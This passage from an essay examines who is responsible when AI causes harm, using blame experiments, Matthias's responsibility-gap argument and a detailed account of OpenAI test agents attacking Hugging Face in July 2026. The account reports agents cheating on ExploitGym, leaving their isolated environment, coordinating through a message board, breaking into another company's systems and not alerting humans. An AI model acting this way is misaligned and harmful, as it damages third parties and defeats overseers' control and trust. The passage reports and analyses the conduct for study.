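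Carro and Lagnado think participants may have been asking themselves whether the developer should have expected some harm, not this particular robbery. If so, participants were using the kind of broad description that Abungu wants courts to use when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. But the ratings do not show which description they had in mind.

The last experiment came closest to changing only the level of description. It divided the AI into a language model that planned the robbery and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame rating fell from 50 to 28 and his foreseeability rating from 42 to 18. His request was no more dangerous in one version than in the other, and he had no more reason to expect a robbery. When he had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made almost no difference.

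This result suggests that describing a machine in more detail can reduce the blame on the person using it, at least when that person's fault is unclear. But the participants who read about the divided AI were a separate sample, about eight years older on average than those who read about the undivided one. They also had three parties to judge instead of two. Their ratings may have been lower because they were dividing responsibility among more parties, as Joo's participants had to. An experimenter could check this by describing the AI in the same detail but asking for a single rating of the whole system.

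### Neurons or reasons

Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran had tested a clearer change of level in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007), but with human decisions. Participants read that earlier events completely cause people's decisions. One version described the causes as chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain, and the other described them as thoughts, desires and plans. Participants were more willing to regard people as free and morally responsible when they read the psychological version.

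People's decisions were equally determined in both versions, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference. Nahmias and his co-authors concluded that many people find mechanistic explanations more threatening to responsibility than determinism itself. In later work, Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that people often take such descriptions to mean that thoughts and desires don't affect what people do.

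That inference resembles Kim's exclusion argument, in which a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a higher-level one. Its conclusion does not follow from the neural description alone. If neural processes realise a person's plans, she can decide because of both her plans and her neurons. On that view, the two versions could describe the same decision, and her responsibility for it could not depend on which version a psychologist used.

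The result does not apply directly to AI. A neural description of a person may seem to leave no one to blame. A description of an AI system's weights may also make the system seem less blameworthy, but people can still blame a user, a developer or a company.

### Grammar, mind and level

Researchers in these experiments often make three changes together. One is a change of grammar, which alters who or what a sentence presents as performing the action. In a study described by Petersen and Almor, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky told participants about a restaurant accident in which either Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Participants blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, after the first version. Another group later replicated the result.

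Attributing more of a mind to a system adds claims about what it knows, wants or intends. Someone who blames Tony for making an intentional decision may be responding to such claims in the story rather than just to its wording. If those claims were true, they would be a reason to treat Tony differently from a simple filter. Changing the level of description, by contrast, selects different facts about the same system or decision, and all of them may be true.

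| Experiment | Grammar | Attributed mind | Level | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky (a human accident) | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Epstein and colleagues, second experiment | Changed | Changed | Same | Partly changed |
| Petersen and Almor | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
| Hou and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Changed in places | Same |
| Joo, second study | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
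| Carro and Lagnado, divided AI | Same | Mostly the same | Partly changed | Same |
| Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (human decisions) | Same | Changed with the level | Changed | Same |

The best evidence on grammar alone and the clearest test of the level of description both concern humans. The experiments on AI vary grammar together with how much of a mind the wording attributes to the AI, or change the level of description only partly. For example, Hou's group could change "AI is crafting content" to "AI is being used to produce content", which uses a less human verb and also presents the AI as a tool rather than the actor.

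Researchers could vary the level of description by itself, except at the intentional level. They could tell one group that Dr. A.I.'s weights made a dangerous answer the most probable one, a second that the program matched the patient's symptoms with the wrong remedy, and a third that it gave dangerous advice. All three descriptions would be of the same event, and none would mention a goal. A description at the intentional level would also have to attribute a mind to the program.

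### Judgments of responsibility and responsibility itself

Epstein and colleagues say their results concern what people think, not who ought to be accountable. Such results still matter in court because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and juries make many of these decisions in American negligence cases. Lawyers on both sides therefore have a motive to learn which wording helps their case. But even if the results help predict a verdict, they don't show whether it is justified. A company that skipped its safety tests was equally careless whether its lawyer says "the model gave the advice" or "we used a model to give the advice".

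Carro and Lagnado also say that their results count against responsibility gaps, because participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. This does not follow, because people might blame a developer who met none of the conditions of responsibility. The ratings count only against the prediction that people will stop blaming humans once machines act on their own.

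Some philosophers would give ordinary judgments more authority than this. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that responsibility is bound up with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that the practice of holding people responsible needs no outside justification as a whole. If so, there may be no standard of responsibility wholly independent of that practice. But the practice includes correcting judgments that rest on a mistake. People who saw both accounts of Mrs. Smith and the candle would probably decide that she deserved the same blame in each, though they would probably assign different blame to a man who asked for money and a man who ordered a robbery.

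## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Carro and Lagnado asked people to judge an imaginary AI system that had decided by itself to rob a bank. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and datasets for developers to share.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

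### The test and the attack

Each agent was a separate run of a language model with access to a computer. OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work, to measure their full ability.

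From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. The next day, one that could not solve its task began leaving messages where other agents might see them. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some had also reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 took part in the attack, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloading four private code repositories.

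About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it describes | Main evidence |
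|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks and weak isolation | The test environment | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were ones no model had ever solved |
| Training that rewarded scores | How OpenAI produced the model | Cheating became more common during training |
| A wish to learn how the test was scored | A single agent, at the intentional level | The agents' written reasoning |
| Coordination | The agents as a group | Over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack |
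| Company decisions | OpenAI | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. If 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been difficult rather than impossible, though ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all the tasks are impossible, more than the 22% that no model had solved. The figures may differ because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, so an agent could pass an impossible task by cheating.

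An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another way to pass, but not why it would look inside another company's systems. OpenAI's account of the training helps explain the latter. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. Unauthorised communication did not become more frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

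This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A rise during training fits the explanation, but a comparison with a second model trained without rewards for the cheating would be more convincing.

OpenAI came closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense when it gave models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could then fall more than a hundredfold. Agents were also more likely to join the message board if OpenAI had allowed them to work for longer. These are a company's preliminary findings about its own products. If they are right, a description of the model alone cannot explain the attack, because the model's behaviour also depends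 heavily on its setting, which OpenAI chose.

### Cheating on the test or studying the scorer

OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that would mark their answers worked.

METR's best evidence indicates that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine a record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They therefore wanted to make a flag look honestly obtained, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer made its decisions.

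METR also had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. These categories overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both a solution and a clue about the scorer.

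Some evidence also supports OpenAI's version. On 8 July, agents were asking one another for publicly available material on Hugging Face about OpenAI's tests, and most of the cheating OpenAI found in training involved looking up answers. OpenAI's version may describe how the agents first became interested in Hugging Face, while METR's fits the attack itself better.

The agents were cheating on both versions, but the remedies differ. Keeping solutions off the internet would have done little to stop agents that wanted to study the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. A description of their inputs and outputs would make the days of further work look pointless, but an intentional description that includes their false belief about the scorer explains why they carried on. OpenAI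 could check this explanation by repeating the test in a secure setting and telling the agents that only the flag counts. If METR is right, many of them should submit it and stop.

METR's investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so their conclusions depend heavily on the reading done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. Experiments on fine-tuned models have also shown that a model's stated beliefs may have little effect on what it does. In this attack, though, hundreds of agents acted in line with their stated belief for days.

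METR found that many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This contradicts an early Fortune article, which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

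### Did the group have an aim that no agent had?

A group can reach a decision that every member rejects. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use such results to argue that a group's attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes. Suppose three agents all think they should attack a company only if their task is impossible, the company has information about the scorer, and there is no easier way to get that information.

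| | Task is impossible | Company has the information | No easier way | Should attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents unanimously decide against attacking if they vote on that question directly, but they attack if they vote on each condition separately and act on the results. In the second case, the group would be pursuing an aim that no agent had, and asking the agents individually whether to attack could not have revealed this.

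METR's evidence shows nothing like this. The agents joined one by one, usually for reasons that applied to their own tasks. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Individual agents, including a coordinator that sent out hundreds of assignments, also had the wider aim of finding a way to fool the scorer on every task.

Some agents worked towards results that could not help them. They risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, or arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after they had stopped running. One wrote that it should "obey collective". These agents took on an aim from the group, and it became their own aim too.

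List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it has its own aims and its own picture of the world, and acts on them fairly consistently. The agents on the message board had some of what this requires, including rules for vetoing one another's plans and a way for an agent about to run out of time to pass its work to a successor. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and some agents ignored requests to wait. All the main coordinators of the attack stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and activity then fell sharply.

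The evidence that the group had abilities no single agent had is stronger. METR thinks a single agent would probably not have achieved some of the group's results, even with a very long time to work. A developer who tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what they can do together. Treating the agents in the attack as hundreds of separate parties may also be misleading, since nearly all were copies of one model. METR suggests this is why they often understood each other's very short messages immediately.

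### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Warnings that AI systems cheat had been public for years. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going in circles instead of finishing the race. In September 2024 OpenAI described a closer precedent in its safety report on the o1 model. The target of a hacking exercise had failed to start, and o1 got the flag, the text it was meant to find, by going outside the exercise to the system that ran it. OpenAI considered this benign but acknowledged it had elements of power-seeking. At least 16% of agents' successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more had involved cheating, according to *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, URIBurner's online summary of a report that METR published in May 2026.

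OpenAI also had information no one else had. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and got onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

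| Description of what happened | Could specialists elsewhere have foreseen it? | Could OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated on a test | Yes | Yes |
| Agents left their test environment | Yes, at least on a small scale | Yes, since it had already happened |
| Agents broke into another company's systems | Perhaps | Probably, if it had followed up the earlier incidents |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist | No | No |

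The third row is the most disputable. In May, agents had used Hugging Face users' login credentials, found online, to look for a file and create a repository on the site. OpenAI does not say that anyone there knew this at the time. One of the investigators, a specialist in AI risk, wrote a personal account on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If such a specialist was surprised, a company could reasonably have failed to expect an attack on this scale, though the investigator had not seen OpenAI's internal alerts in May and June.

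The size of the test made at least one escape more likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and OpenAI runs 20,000 of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. OpenAI could therefore be almost certain that any given agent would not escape and still have good reason to expect that at least one would. Once the agents can share discoveries, one success may be enough to let all of them out.

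OpenAI also had a suitable precaution, since it was already monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents. It has since extended this monitoring to tests, and says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. Such monitoring could work however the agents got out.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

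1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, because it follows rules that it has acquired from experience and that no person wrote.
3. Nobody therefore has the control that responsibility requires over some of the things such a machine does.
4. The machine is not responsible for them either.
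5. When one of these actions causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias doubted that people would stop using such machines, so he thought society would have to deal with the gap.

The argument depends on what counts as predicting a machine's behaviour. If predicting behaviour means predicting particular actions, the second premise is true of OpenAI's agents, since nobody could have said which agent would find a way into Hugging Face or when. But the first premise is then much too strict, since it would excuse the owner of Sileno and Zurek's attack dog just because the owner didn't know whom the dog would bite.

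If it means predicting the general kind of behaviour, the first premise is plausible but the second is false here. OpenAI could predict that some agents would try to get out of the test environment, because others had done so weeks earlier. Matthias's conclusion requires both premises to be true under the same description of the behaviour, and it is hard to find such a description for this attack.

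A defender could object that anyone can predict that a powerful machine might do some harm. This is a fair objection to a prediction as broad as "the agents might do something bad". It is weaker against "the agents might leave the test environment", because that prediction gives OpenAI a reason to isolate the agents better, watch them more closely or delay the test. Matthias's argument works best when even the general kind of harm is a surprise. This may have been the case in 2024, when researchers were surprised that training a model on insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis.

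His premise about control raises a further difficulty. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and on 20 July it did, but between 8 and 13 July it did not know that it had a reason to. Even if this counts as a loss of control, OpenAI's ignorance is a poor excuse, because it resulted partly from the company's decision not to monitor tests as it monitored its coding agents.

### Too many responsible people

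Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, the harm a machine does is sometimes nobody's fault, like the harm from an unavoidable accident. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator who allowed the machine to be too dangerous. This is a good answer to Matthias if a person knowingly accepted a risk. It may seem too easy to people who think a serious wrong has happened and that calling it an accident ignores the victim.

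In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*, Maximilian Kiener agrees that AI creates a serious problem about responsibility, but he thinks the problem is that so many people are responsible for the harm that it is hard to know how to deal with them all. At OpenAI they might include the people who rewarded cheating during training, those who set impossible tasks, the staff who let the June test continue, whoever approved the restart and the executives who decided how much to spend on monitoring.

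Kiener's claim fits this list, but he has to show that each of these people knew enough and had enough control. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be impossible to say that any one of them is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and warned that people also tend to blame the computer.

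According to OpenAI, one team saw agents using a message board in May and other staff saw it again in June, but in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. These leaders had the authority to cancel the tests, but the staff who knew about the board may not have. No individual may have had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires, although OpenAI as a whole had both.

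This differs from Matthias's gap because it would arise even if the agents were perfectly predictable. Kiener could reply that the leaders were responsible for a system in which such news failed to reach them. That reply is persuasive if they had reason to suspect the system was poor, and the outage in early July gave them some. But they would then be responsible for bad organisation, which is less serious than knowingly letting dangerous agents run.

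The company can still be held responsible as a single party, and courts have had to decide what a company knows when each employee knows only some of the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this where an offence requires a guilty state of mind, because the combined state of mind may be one that no employee ever had.

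### What AB 316 rules out

A California law called AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under its main provision, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not use the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

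The law still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to argue that others were partly at fault. OpenAI could claim that something other than its agents caused the harm, that nobody could reasonably have expected it, or that Hugging Face had failed to protect its systems. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

AB 316 does not settle whether a harm was foreseeable, or specify how generally a court should describe the harm when deciding. A company can't argue that it isn't liable because the agents acted by themselves, but it can argue that they did something so unusual that it could not have foreseen it. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, so a court will have to decide how far a defendant can rely on the agents' independence to show that their behaviour was unforeseeable.

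The law rules out the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap, in which the machine's own choice breaks the link between the company and the harm. A court doesn't have to decide whether the agents had goals to reach this result. It can accept everything METR says about their reasons and still refuse to treat those reasons as a defence.

### The lawsuits and the state's inquiry

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. LASST treats the company and its agents as one actor, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is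 completely without merit.

Meeting the "knowingly" requirement may be the hardest part of LASST's case, and AB 316 does not help with it. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended. LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If the law requires knowledge that the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems, that allegation may not be enough. The result could depend on how specific the knowledge has to be, as in the dispute over B2C2's trading program.

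LASST must also show that it was harmed, since it does not own the computers. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it diverted resources from its normal work to inform regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of harm in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna under the state's unfair competition law. LASST's suit also alleges a breach of that law.

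California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

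Bonta's case is mainly about how the company operates, so he has less need to show what any employee knew about Hugging Face. In a statement, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions are plausible for agents getting into other organisations' systems in general, but not for the particular attack that METR reconstructed.

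OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This reply may help show that OpenAI's conduct was normal for the industry. But if every lab had identified the problem before July, it also supports Bonta's claim that the harm was foreseeable.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation, so the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Anscombe raised a similar problem when she asked whether a man who pumps poisoned water performs one act or several. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the maximum total would be $400,000. If each of the 700 agents' part in the Hugging Face attack counted as a separate violation, the maximum for that attack alone would be $3.5 million.

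Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, Florida has since cited the attack in asking for a temporary injunction against what it calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved, and from giving ChatGPT "false human attributes".

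| Plaintiff | Who or what the case describes | What it says about knowledge or foresight |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI acting through its agents | OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control |
| California | The company's testing, culture and public statements | The attack was foreseeable |
| Florida | A dangerous product and the company that makes it | OpenAI is taking reckless risks |

None of these cases depends on what happened in the model's weights, or on whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.
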